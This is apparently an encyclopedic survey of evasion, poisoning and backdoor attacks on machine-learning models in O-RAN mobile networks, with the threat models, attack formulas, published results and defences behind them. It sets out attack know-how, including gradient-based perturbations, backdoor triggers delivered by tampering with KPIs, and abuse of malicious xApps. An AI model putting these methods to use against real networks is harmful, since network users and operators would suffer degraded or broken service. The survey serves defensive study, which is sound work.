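# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on machine learning in mobile radio networks

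## Machine learning in mobile radio networks and the three kinds of attack

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate change to a model's data or training that makes the model produce a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers showed such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and found an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since tried these attacks on models that help run mobile phone networks. Those models choose the direction of radio beams, recognise interference, move users between cells and divide spectrum among services, so a wrong output can slow or break people's connections. The published demonstrations used simulations, recorded datasets, emulators and laboratory testbeds.

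A radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and their software, which connect phones and other devices to the operator's core network. Traditionally, a single vendor defined the interfaces between the parts and tailored the software to its own equipment (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, 2022). The O-RAN Alliance, which five large operators founded in 2018, publishes specifications for an alternative architecture called O-RAN. O-RAN splits the RAN into parts that different vendors can supply, joins them by open interfaces, and adds a platform on which third-party applications can control the radio.

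### From a phone's measurement to a command

Phones regularly measure the strength of reference signals, which are fixed patterns that base stations transmit for this purpose. In an invented example, a phone near the edge of a cell measures −108 dBm from its own cell and −97 dBm from a neighbouring cell (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal). The phone reports both measurements to its base station.

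An O-RAN base station has three parts, which *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The radio unit is at the antenna site and handles the radio signal. The distributed unit does most of the remaining signal processing and schedules users, allocating spectrum in units called physical resource blocks (PRBs). The central unit manages connections, including measurement reports and handovers between cells. Together these parts condense many readings into key performance indicators (KPIs) such as throughput, error rate or signal strength, each covering a window of time and a particular phone, cell or service. O-RAN's documents call these key performance measurements (KPMs).

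The base station sends KPIs over the E2 interface to the near-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The controller first sends a subscription request that names the measurements to report and the event that should trigger each message, such as the end of a fixed period. If the base station accepts, it sends an "indication" message each time that event occurs. The traffic is modest, averaging 3.5 megabits per second for ten phones with updates every 250 milliseconds on the testbed in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023).

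The near-real-time RIC is a software platform that runs applications called xApps. According to *xDevSM* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building xApps, the platform provides a database for RAN information, a messaging system, connections to the open interfaces and tools for managing conflicts. Several xApps can read measurements from the database through a component called the Shared Data Layer, so an altered entry can affect any of them.

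An xApp that steers traffic would now read the phone's two signal values, combine them with other KPIs into a list of numbers and pass the list to its model. *xAppGen* (2026), a paper on a system that writes xApps from plain-language instructions, describes their control logic as typically either a set of rules or a machine-learning model. If the model outputs "neighbour cell", the xApp sends a control request back over E2. The base station carries out the handover and acknowledges it, or returns a failure message if it cannot. The acknowledgement confirms only that the command was executable, so it is the same whether the new cell is better or worse.

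This loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time RIC handles decisions on timescales above 1 second. It runs inside the operator's management system and hosts applications called rApps. It uses historical data from the whole network and sends policies to the near-real-time RIC over an interface called A1. These policies limit the decisions xApps can make but do not contain radio commands.

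Mayhoub and colleagues write that operators usually train models at this upper level too, then install them where they will run. The phone's reading may therefore reach a model twice, first as a live input and weeks later as a training example. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) lists throughput, packet loss, PRB use and signal strength among the data used both to train the models in xApps and rApps and to drive their decisions.

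### Where the models are, and how far they have got

Five functions recur in the research on attacks. In the table, "spectrogram" means an image of signal energy over time and frequency, and "network slice" means a portion of the network that an operator sets aside for one customer or type of service.

| Function | Typical input | Output | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam selection | Signal strength on some beams, or on the same beams earlier | The beam likely to be strongest | Base station or phone |
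| Interference classification | A spectrogram, or KPIs | Interference present or absent | xApp |
| Traffic steering | Signal and throughput KPIs of each phone | The cell that should serve the phone | xApp |
| Slicing | KPIs of each slice | PRBs and scheduling rules for each slice | xApp |
| Traffic prediction | Past load | Expected load | rApp |

Mayhoub and colleagues explain that raw radio samples are bulky and contain users' data, so some applications instead send the near-real-time RIC a spectrogram, which is an image derived from the samples. A model that classifies interference may therefore be an ordinary image classifier, and attacks from computer vision work on it with little change.

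Standardisation has gone furthest for beam prediction. 3GPP, the body that writes the 5G specifications, included it in Release 19, along with models that predict the state of the radio channel and models that locate a phone (Gao, Wu and colleagues, *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, 2026). The core work ended in 2025, while conformance work for devices continues through 2026, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025). A harder case, in which a model on the phone compresses channel information and a matching model on the network side reconstructs it, moved to Release 20. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) sets out the plans for that release.

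For beams, however, 3GPP standardised only the signalling around a model. Gao and colleagues point out that it supplies no standard dataset and recommends no baseline model. Researchers therefore have no reference beam predictor to attack, and published attacks on beam selection target models that research groups built and trained themselves.

The same is largely true of O-RAN. The O-RAN Alliance has specified the interfaces, the format of KPI reports and a workflow for training and managing models, but has left the models themselves to developers. The gaps are larger for deep reinforcement learning (DRL), which many slicing studies use. DRL trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding good results over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reviewed the specifications and found no standard descriptor specific to DRL controllers. Mayhoub and colleagues treat slicing,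 traffic steering and interference mitigation mainly as applications that researchers propose and test.

There is better evidence of commercial use for rApps than for xApps. In July 2025 AT&T and Ericsson announced a third-party rApp on AT&T's live network, which they claimed was the first anywhere. *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (Sbeglia Nin, 2025) lists the application's inputs as network telemetry and policy goals, but does not say whether it contains a learned model. By March 2026 the consultants van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) saw operators adopting rApps faster, in *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*. According to the O-RAN Alliance's *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks*, rApps may prove the most influential part of O-RAN, but many in the industry say that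 deployment is taking longer than they expected. Most of the literature is about attacks on xApps, and for now these are mostly attacks on research prototypes.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker controls. Three of its classes matter here.

In an **evasion attack**, the attacker changes the input to a trained, running model, usually by a small amount, to make the output wrong without altering the model. In the example above, an attacker who changes the reading from −97 dBm to −112 dBm before it reaches the xApp keeps the phone in the weaker cell. The error lasts as long as the false input does.

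A **poisoning attack** comes earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. The resulting model is worse or biased for everyone who uses it, even on honest inputs. Groen and colleagues describe a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. An xApp trained on such reports learns incorrect information about the network and retains it after the phone has left.

A **backdoor attack** also begins in training, when the attacker teaches the model to give a chosen output whenever its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so it passes its tests. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data, to plant the backdoor, and run-time data, to present the trigger. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) describes the O-RAN version,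 in which the attacker tampers with KPIs in the training set, waits until the operator installs the xApp, and then sends the trigger by altering KPIs on the E2 interface.

A forged KPI can therefore belong to any of these attacks, depending on when it arrives and what the model has already learned. Some O-RAN papers use "poisoning" for any tampering with KPIs, even when the model is already trained and only its live input changes. Lacava and colleagues, for example, write of "poisoned control loops" when they introduce an attacker who influences an agent's input. From here on, false KPIs fed to a trained model count as evasion, whatever a paper's title calls them, unless they carry a trigger planted during training. The distinction affects the choice of defense, because cleaning the training data does not stop evasion, and protecting the E2 link does not fix a model that learned from bad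 data.

### How an attacker computes the change

Random noise rarely fools a good model, so the usual methods look for the change that does the most harm within a fixed limit. They find it using the gradient, which developers also use to train the model.

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and raises the loss by adjusting $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does so in one step:

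$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every input value then moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

A linear detector shows why small changes are enough. Such a detector might multiply each of 100 input values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, add up the results and report interference if the total exceeds a threshold. To hide interference, an attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 together lower it by 0.5. A signal that scored 0.3 above the threshold now scores 0.2 below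 it. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, the changes would have mostly cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been about 0.05, a tenth as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this to $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. The score moves by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly, while the common suspicion at the time was that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.25, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images altered by FGSM. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, a defence that adds FGSM examples with their correct labels to the training,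 reduced the same kind of network's error rate on such images to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{t}$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. The search commonly starts from a random point within the limit, as it does in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks. For the linear detector, PGD does no better than a single step, since the best direction is the same everywhere and the score still moves by 0.5. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss the most damaging point, while PGD can correct the direction at each small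 step.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each example. They argued that a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand a wide range of gradient-based attacks. They based this on how the search behaved, not on a proof, but the argument helped make PGD the standard test of a defence.

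Both formulas treat each input as freely adjustable, which is more realistic for the pixels of a spectrogram than for KPIs. Mayhoub and colleagues cite an analysis in which signal strength, signal quality and the choice of modulation were tightly coupled. An attack that raises one of them and lowers another may produce a record that no real phone would send, and a simple plausibility check might catch it. NIST describes the same problem in network security, where two studies found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced infeasible examples. A high success rate against a KPI-based model is therefore more meaningful if the altered KPIs are still plausible as measurements.

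In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The attacker can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which NIST reports typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The attacker can also record pairs of inputs and outputs, train a **surrogate model** to imitate the target, run FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, and send the result to the target.

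The surrogate method works because different models tend to make similar mistakes, though not always to the same degree. In the digit experiments, examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the original network 40.9% of the time, and examples computed on the original fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time. Papers also describe intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. The routes into an O-RAN network determine whether an attacker could gain such knowledge or get into a position to alter the data.

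### What counts as success

Studies of these attacks report different measures, and a high value on one does not imply a high value on another. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right. Network performance is what users or operators experience, such as throughput, delay or dropped connections.

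Suppose a classifier is right on 960 of 1,000 clean inputs, with interference present in half of them and the errors spread evenly. If an attacker alters all 500 interference inputs and the classifier labels 450 of them "no interference", the attack success rate (ASR) is 90% and accuracy drops from 96% to 53%. If the attacker alters only 50 of them and the classifier gets 45 wrong, the ASR is still 90%, but accuracy drops only to 91.7%, so the attack would be much harder to notice.

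An ASR also needs a baseline measured without an attack. This classifier misses 4% of interference with no attacker present, and a DRL agent with only a handful of actions will sometimes choose the attacker's target action without being attacked. For a backdoor, accuracy on clean inputs matters as much as the ASR, because a model that performs badly without its trigger is unlikely to be deployed. Traffic forecasts are not simply right or wrong, so studies of attacks on them usually report the increase in forecasting error.

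How much a wrong output harms the network depends on what the output controls. A missed interference warning does far more harm in a crowded cell than in an idle one. The ASR and the damage to the network therefore have to be measured separately, and Lacava and colleagues are unusual in measuring both. Their backdoors reached an ASR of about 0.9, and when they ran the compromised xApps in a live O-RAN deployment on Colosseum, a large network emulator, users' throughput fell by 87% on average.

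## How an attacker could reach a model inside an O-RAN network

Every attack on a network's models assumes some access to their data or training. In the earlier example, someone could falsify the reading of −97 dBm at several points. The phone could send a wrong value, or the base station could alter a correct one. An attacker on the E2 link could change the message carrying the reading, and a malicious xApp could overwrite the reading in the shared database. An attack can also start outside the network, if a developer trains the model on a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned or an operator buys an application with a backdoor already in it.

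### Six kinds of attacker

Habler and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom worked out what different attackers could do in an O-RAN network. They describe each attacker by access (the data and models the attacker can read, query or change) and knowledge (what the attacker knows about the model and its training).

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can obtain |
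|---|---|---|
| Developer of an O-RAN application | One application and the container it runs in | Depends on the application; for one that trains models, the training data and model settings |
| Developer of O-RAN platform software | A RIC's or base station's software, and every application on it | Depends on where the software runs; at most, training data, model settings and the model's confidence scores |
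| Supplier of container software | Every container in the network | Training data, model settings and confidence scores |
| Supplier of hardware | All software on that hardware | Training data, model settings and confidence scores |
| Phone or other user device | Its own signals and behaviour | The general task of the model, and the decisions that affect the device |
| Supplier of data or models | The training set, the training process and the model | Full knowledge of all three |

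Habler and colleagues assume that an outsider may break into a supplier in this table and use its products to get into the network, so the supplier itself need not be malicious. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software.

Their analysis covers seven threats. The first two are evasion and "model corruption", their term for the result of poisoning. Four concern secrecy: an attacker may learn whether a particular record was in the training data, infer general properties of that data, reconstruct parts of it, or copy the model. The last is resource exhaustion, in which crafted inputs slow the model.

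To rank attacks for a particular application, they multiply three numbers:

$$\text{risk} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood}$$

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and is based on results in earlier research. For example, white-box poisoning scores 1, while evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions scores 0.5. Impact is the analyst's rating of the harm. Likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores on the capabilities the attack requires.

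Their worked example is a malicious phone attacking a traffic-steering model. White-box poisoning had the highest risk score, 7.90, largely because a corrupted model could make wrong decisions for every phone. This is surprising, since their table of attackers lists a phone as having no knowledge of the model's parameters. The score is also high because they assumed that an attacker could download the model from O-RAN's open-source repository. An attacker could not do this if the vendor kept its model private.

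Averaging also hides missing capabilities. If an attack requires four capabilities and the attacker scores 0.8 on three and 0 on the fourth, the likelihood comes out at 0.6, even though the attacker lacks a required capability. The ranking helps an operator decide what to examine first, but its scores are not probabilities.

### Phones and base stations

A phone is the easiest of these positions to obtain, but it gives the attacker the least control. Habler and colleagues tested an evasion attack from this position against an xApp in the O-RAN Software Community's reference software, a common starting point for developers. The xApp's model sorted each phone's signal into "excellent", "good", "average" or "poor". The hypothetical attacker wanted excellent service while appearing to have a poor signal. The apparent poor signal would set off false alerts and needless handovers.

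The attack used HopSkipJump, a black-box method that needs only the model's decisions. It starts from one poor and one excellent signal, searches between them for the point where the model's classification changes, and then adjusts the input along that boundary. In one example, the model classified the resulting record as poor, although expert thresholds classed it as excellent.

This attack ran offline on simulated data, and a real phone would face more obstacles. The model's inputs included the load on the whole cell, which one phone can influence only indirectly. The phone would also learn the model's decision only by noticing whether the network moved it to another cell. At one decision per second, 1,000 queries would take about 17 minutes, and the phone's actual signal could change in that time.

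An attacker who controls a base station can falsify readings for every phone it serves. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes fake base-station equipment as a less likely route than a malicious xApp because it requires a significant investment or a serious break-in. Authentication on E2 should also keep out equipment without valid credentials, but it doesn't protect against a genuine base station that an attacker has taken over, because that station still has its credentials.

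### Tampering on the E2 link

If the link between the base station and the near-real-time RIC had no encryption or authentication, an attacker on it could send false KPIs to the RIC and false commands to the base station. O-RAN's specifications call for IPsec on this link. IPsec encrypts each packet and lets the receiver check who sent it, whether anyone changed it, and whether it is a copy of an earlier packet.

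Groen and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection on an O-RAN testbed. IPsec added at most 50 microseconds of processing delay, which is 0.5% of the shortest near-real-time control loop. It also added at least 57 bytes to each packet, so small packets grew most in proportion. For example, a 62-byte acknowledgement became 138 bytes.

The maximum throughput depended mainly on the encryption method. AES-GCM, whose operations can run in parallel, reached 1,370 megabits per second, compared with 573 for AES-CCM and about 510 for AES-CBC. Longer keys made almost no difference. Even the slowest method could handle more than 140 times the E2 traffic for the testbed's ten phones. The processor limited throughput, and encryption could slow down traffic more on interfaces that carry more data or on base stations with little spare computing power.

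Given these figures, performance is a weak reason to leave E2 unencrypted. Encryption makes tampering on the link much harder, but it protects data only while it crosses the link. IPsec will still deliver a false reading supplied by a phone or base station, and other parts of the platform can still alter a message after the RIC has decrypted it.

### A malicious xApp and the shared database

Dayaratne and colleagues call a malicious xApp a highly plausible route because it costs little to deploy. They compare it with the harmful apps that get into phone app stores despite the stores' checks. They assume the attacker can read and write the shared database and send commands over E2. To support this, they cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group, which found that the near-real-time RIC's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Authentication identifies the xApp making a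 request, and authorisation determines what that xApp may do.

To address this, the Alliance now requires the near-real-time RIC to authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the Shared Data Layer, according to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. Each xApp receives an operator-signed certificate, and role-based access rules limit which data it may use. The paper concludes that attackers could still compromise the system.

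The risk from a malicious xApp depends heavily on how narrowly the operator grants write access to the database. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) explains that xApps can both read from the database and write to it. In the reference traffic-steering system, one xApp collects KPIs and stores them there for the others. An energy-saving xApp might need to read those KPIs and store its own results, but it has no reason to overwrite the originals. If its role lets it overwrite them anyway, authentication will not prevent a false entry, because the entry comes from an xApp with a valid certificate. The experiments in which a malicious xApp misleads an interference classifier depend on this kind of write access.

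An xApp might also get around the rules by exploiting flaws in the platform. Salim and Lin, in *Open RAN*, report research by National Taiwan University of Science and Technology with the security companies Trend Micro and CTOne on the O-RAN Software Community's reference code. They describe three weaknesses:

- The component that handles E2 connections crashed when it received a message it did not expect. This flaw has a public identifier from 2023, CVE-2023-41628.
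- Any xApp could use a management function that shut down the RIC's E2 services, because the function had no access control.
- An xApp could impersonate the E2 component on the platform's internal network and redirect E2 traffic through itself.

The first two weaknesses cut models off from their data and would probably be noticed quickly. Phones may still stay connected, since O-RAN base stations can work without the RIC, but Salim and Lin expect performance to suffer. The third weakness is more useful for attacking a model, because the xApp could intercept data it has no permission to read. An attacker who could also change that data would have the access that an evasion attack needs. Salim and Lin recommend checking each xApp strictly before installation and giving it as few privileges as possible.

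The flaws were in reference code, and commercial products may not share them. The research shows what an attacker could do to such software, but it is not evidence of an attack on an operator's commercial network.

### Data and applications from outside suppliers

An attacker can poison a public dataset without access to the network, but the attack works only if someone trains a deployed model on that dataset. A developer without its own network seems most likely to do so. An operator that trains on its own records avoids this risk but may still collect poisoned data. Habler and colleagues point out that traffic-steering models retrain on measurements from phones, and that the reference system did not check those measurements for attacks. In their example, they rated tampering with the training data as "very easy" but tampering with the labels as "very hard", because expert rules assigned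 the labels.

A backdoored application gets further into the network because the operator installs it deliberately. *The O-RAN ALLIANCE Security Work Group Continues to Advance O-RAN Security* (O-RAN Alliance, 2026) summarises the current checks. The vendor must sign each application, and the operator's management system must verify the signature. Every software delivery must include a signed list of its components. Applications that use the platform's programming interfaces must authenticate with certificates and receive only the permissions they need. In July 2026, the O-RAN Alliance announced stronger requirements against unauthorised software installation and a new specification for the onboarding service (*59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026*, 2026).

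A valid signature shows who supplied the package and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The package still passes if the vendor, or someone who had broken into the vendor's systems, planted the backdoor before signing. A list of software components would not reveal the backdoor either, because the trigger is in the model's learned parameters. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) starts from the Alliance's requirements and discusses what further evidence an operator should want before running a third party's application.

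After a backdoored model is installed, the attacker must still present the trigger. Protecting E2 and the database can help block the trigger, although it cannot detect the backdoor. A trigger that an ordinary phone could produce through its own behaviour would avoid both protections. The attack discussed later, on an agent that allocates resources to network slices, therefore depends on how the trigger reaches the agent as well as how the attacker planted the backdoor.

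Checks at installation also cannot detect changes made afterwards. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, reviewed eight O-RAN security documents and found no concrete way to verify that a running xApp or rApp is still the approved version. They built one for xApps. The near-real-time RIC sends the xApp a fresh number, the xApp computes a short fingerprint from that number and its own program code, and the RIC compares this with a fingerprint of a trusted copy.

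The check took less than 40 milliseconds for an xApp of about 10 megabytes. It detected altered and injected code, but missed changes outside the executable part of memory. A neural network's parameters are usually stored as data, so the check would probably miss a model that an attacker swapped in after installation. A model that had a backdoor from the start would also pass, since the trusted copy would contain the same backdoor.

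### Requirements for the models themselves

The Alliance's 2026 summary includes AI security as a category of mandatory requirements, covering the integrity and confidentiality of models, secure sourcing and cleaning of data, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training, and differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about individual training records. The summary sets no minimum level of resistance to attack, so two vendors could both use adversarial training and deliver very different protection.

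Some of the techniques slow training and reduce accuracy. Habler and colleagues cite a study in which data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training, made the model 10% more robust but reduced accuracy by 1–3% and made training take five times as long. That may be acceptable for a model that trains occasionally in the non-real-time RIC, but much less so for one that has to retrain often.

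Independent certification does not yet cover the platforms that host these models. The Alliance's first security certificate, announced in July 2026, covers the radio unit. The Alliance's plans for 2026 also included assurance specifications for the distributed unit and for the management system that contains the non-real-time RIC, but not for the near-real-time RIC, where xApps run.

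## Transmitted signals that mislead beam selection and spectrum sharing

An attacker with no access to the RIC, the base station or the E2 link can still transmit on the network's frequencies. The transmission mixes with the genuine signal at the receiver, so a model that takes the received signal as input gets both. An attacker can also make an ordinary phone send false reports. Researchers have tried both approaches in simulations and on public datasets.

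### Pushing a phone onto the wrong beam

Millimetre-wave signals weaken quickly with distance, so base stations concentrate them into narrow beams. When a phone first connects, the base station normally transmits a known signal, called a pilot, on each beam in turn, and the phone reports which was strongest. A neural network can shorten this search by predicting the best beam from measurements of only some of the beams.

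*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a predictor that ran on the phone and used the signal strengths of 12 beams to choose among 24. The simulation placed phones at a million random positions in an area of 50 by 50 metres, with a clear line of sight to the base station. The attacker knew the neural network's parameters and the exact signal strengths.

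Like FGSM, the attack uses the gradient, but it makes the largest changes to the readings that affect the loss most:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1}$$

The denominator adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries, so the changes in $\delta$ have a total size of $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the smallest $\epsilon$ that works, up to a power limit. It first tries half the limit, then three quarters if the network still picks the right beam, or a quarter if it doesn't. It keeps halving the range until it is narrow enough.

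Causing the network to pick a wrong beam may do little harm, since the second-best beam may serve the phone almost as well. Kim and colleagues therefore added a "k-worst beam" attack. It targets the worst beam and subtracts the gradient of that beam's loss, which makes the network more likely to choose it. If this fails, the attack tries the second-worst beam, and so on through k beams.

They compared these attacks with two kinds of jamming at equal power: Gaussian noise, which changes the readings by random amounts, and uniform noise, which spreads its power equally over the beams. Between −40 and −20 decibels relative to the received signal (0.01% to 1% of its power), the computed perturbation reduced accuracy significantly and both kinds of noise did much less. At higher power, all three had similar effects. When the aim was to force the phone onto one of the worst beams, both kinds of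 noise levelled off at about 50%, so the phone landed in the better and worse groups about equally often.

Kim and colleagues point out that the attack worked even with changes too small for typical hardware to resolve. They present this as a sign of how vulnerable the network is, but it also makes the result less realistic. Adding 1% more power, spread evenly across the readings, changes each one by about 0.04 decibels, which rounding or measurement error would probably hide.

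*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) gives exact accuracies for a newer predictor, which runs at the base station and uses 13 reported signal strengths to choose among 128 beams. In a simulation of downtown Boston, it was right 90.3% of the time without an attack. The table shows its accuracy under a white-box attack, with and without defences.

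| Perturbation strength | No defence | Distillation | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 79.5% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| −10 dB | 45.5% | 69.9% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| 0 dB | 4.7% | 45.3% | 72.4% | 85.4% |

Trying the three most likely beams instead of one did not solve the problem. The three included the best beam 98.2% of the time without an attack, but only 53.6% under an attack at −10 dB with no defence.

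These perturbations are large, with a combined size about a third that of the readings at −10 dB and equal to it at 0 dB. Khan and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage at 0 dB came from choosing the direction carefully. A black-box attacker did almost as well, reducing accuracy to 47.8% at −10 dB, but it trained its surrogate on the same clean samples as the target, which an outsider would struggle to obtain.

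The first defence, distillation, trains a second network on the original network's probabilities to make its decisions change less abruptly. The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn altered readings back into clean ones before the predictor sees them. The autoencoder did much better than distillation against strong attacks, but it had trained on attacks of the same type. The attacker also did not know about the autoencoder and computed the gradient of the predictor alone. An attacker who knew about it could compute the gradient through both networks, and the table does not cover that case.

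### Making a free channel look busy

In the US, 5G networks can share the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) band, from 3550 to 3700 MHz, with radar, which has priority. Sensors detect the radar, and a coordinating system controls when base stations may transmit. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) simulated a neural network that makes this decision from 200 power measurements. Without an attack, the network recognised every free channel and missed 5.6% of radar transmissions.

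Because the attacker can't see the network's decisions, it listens for the acknowledgements that phones send when they receive data. It measures the power on the channel and trains a surrogate model to predict when an acknowledgement will follow. In the simulation, the surrogate predicted every successful transmission, and only 4.48% of the attacker's jamming occurred when there was nothing to disrupt. The attacker's position probably helped, because it was 1,010 metres from the radar and the 5G transmitter was 1,000 metres from it, so both would have received the radar signal at similar strength.

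An attacker can jam the data transmission itself, or it can transmit during the short sensing period beforehand so that a free channel seems busy. Sagduyu and colleagues compared the two attacks with data transmissions that lasted nine times as long as the sensing period. An attacker with enough energy to jam the data in 20% of time slots reduced throughput by 19.08%. With the same energy, it could transmit throughout the sensing period of every slot, which reduced throughput by 100%.

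The attacker only needs to transmit noise at the right moment, not a carefully computed perturbation. A conventional detector that measures power would probably also report a busy channel, so the result shows the value of knowing when to transmit more than a weakness specific to neural networks. The error also doesn't cause interference to the radar, because the 5G network stays silent.

### Imitating a phone's radio signature

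The second attack targets a base station that uses a neural network to recognise a particular phone by its signal before admitting it to a network slice. The attacker imitates that signal with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One runs on the attacker's transmitter and generates signals, and the other runs on a separate receiver and tries to distinguish them from the real phone's. As the second improves, the first has to produce better imitations.

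The success rate rose from 60.6% when the phone's signal was 3 decibels weaker than the noise to 66.6% when they were equal and 90.0% when the signal was 3 decibels stronger. The base station's network had made no errors in normal tests, but those tests only required it to distinguish the phone from random signals. The simulation also left out the cryptographic check that a real 5G network performs using a key on the SIM card, so passing the radio test would not be enough to obtain service.

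Sagduyu and colleagues tested a defence in which the base station deliberately rejects a few genuine requests. The attacker learns from the base station's decisions, so these errors corrupt its training data. The base station rejects the requests it is most confident are genuine, since those errors mislead the attacker most. Rejecting 1% reduced the attack's success rate from 90.0% to 68.2%, and rejecting 5% reduced it to 59.4%. Higher rejection rates did not help further. The paper says these tests used the weakest signal, but the 90.0% starting point matches its result for the strongest.

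### An attacker who sees no output

A black-box attacker usually needs to observe the model's output, which rarely leaves the operator's network. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) studied a "myopic" attacker, who lacks this access. This attacker controls only ordinary phones, knows some of the model's inputs from published descriptions, and guesses what to change. The researchers rebuilt six published models from public datasets and altered the raw data in ways a phone could cause. Five of the six models were vulnerable.

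The damage to other users was clearest for a model that divides transmission power among 20 phones according to their reported locations. A phone that overstated its distance from its base station gained about 3% in spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of spectrum, while other phones in the cell lost between 3% and 20%. The network would have to verify reported locations to prevent this. Adversarial training would not help, because the model already gave the right answer for the false location it received.

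Two attacks targeted models that predict the quality of a phone's radio channel. One model used the phone's last 30 quality reports and kept retraining on new ones. A false report of zero once a minute, about 1% of the data, was enough to make its errors accumulate. The other model became much less accurate when the phone reported a false signal strength, but sending only extra packets or extra bytes had no effect. Removing the exposed input or using adversarial training stopped this second attack, but both defences required the operator to guess what the attacker would change.

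When six phones sent extra packets and junk data, the accuracy of a slicing model that separated active from background traffic dropped sharply for three of them but only slightly for the others. Distillation did not help. Random noise also misled a classifier that recognises how a signal is modulated, and it affected a neural network more than a random forest, which is a simpler model.

The attack failed completely against another slicing model, which relied on the network's own data, such as the permitted packet delay. The attacker could change only the hour and day of its connection. The most reliable protection in these tests was therefore to use inputs that outsiders cannot influence, although this does not protect against an insider.

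Apruzzese and colleagues accept that guessing is generally less effective than white-box or black-box attacks, but it requires only a subscription and a modified phone.

### What it takes to deliver a perturbation by radio

In both beam-prediction studies, the simulation adds the perturbation directly to the readings. A real attacker would have to produce the same change at a distant receiver, which requires knowledge of the radio channel, precise timing and enough power.

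The attacker's signal weakens and reflects off objects before it reaches the receiver, so the attacker must know the channel to control what arrives. Raising a reading is fairly easy because it only takes extra power. Lowering one means cancelling part of the pilot, which requires knowing the phase of both the pilot and the attacker's signal at the receiver. The formula used by Kim and colleagues places no extra restriction on lowering readings.

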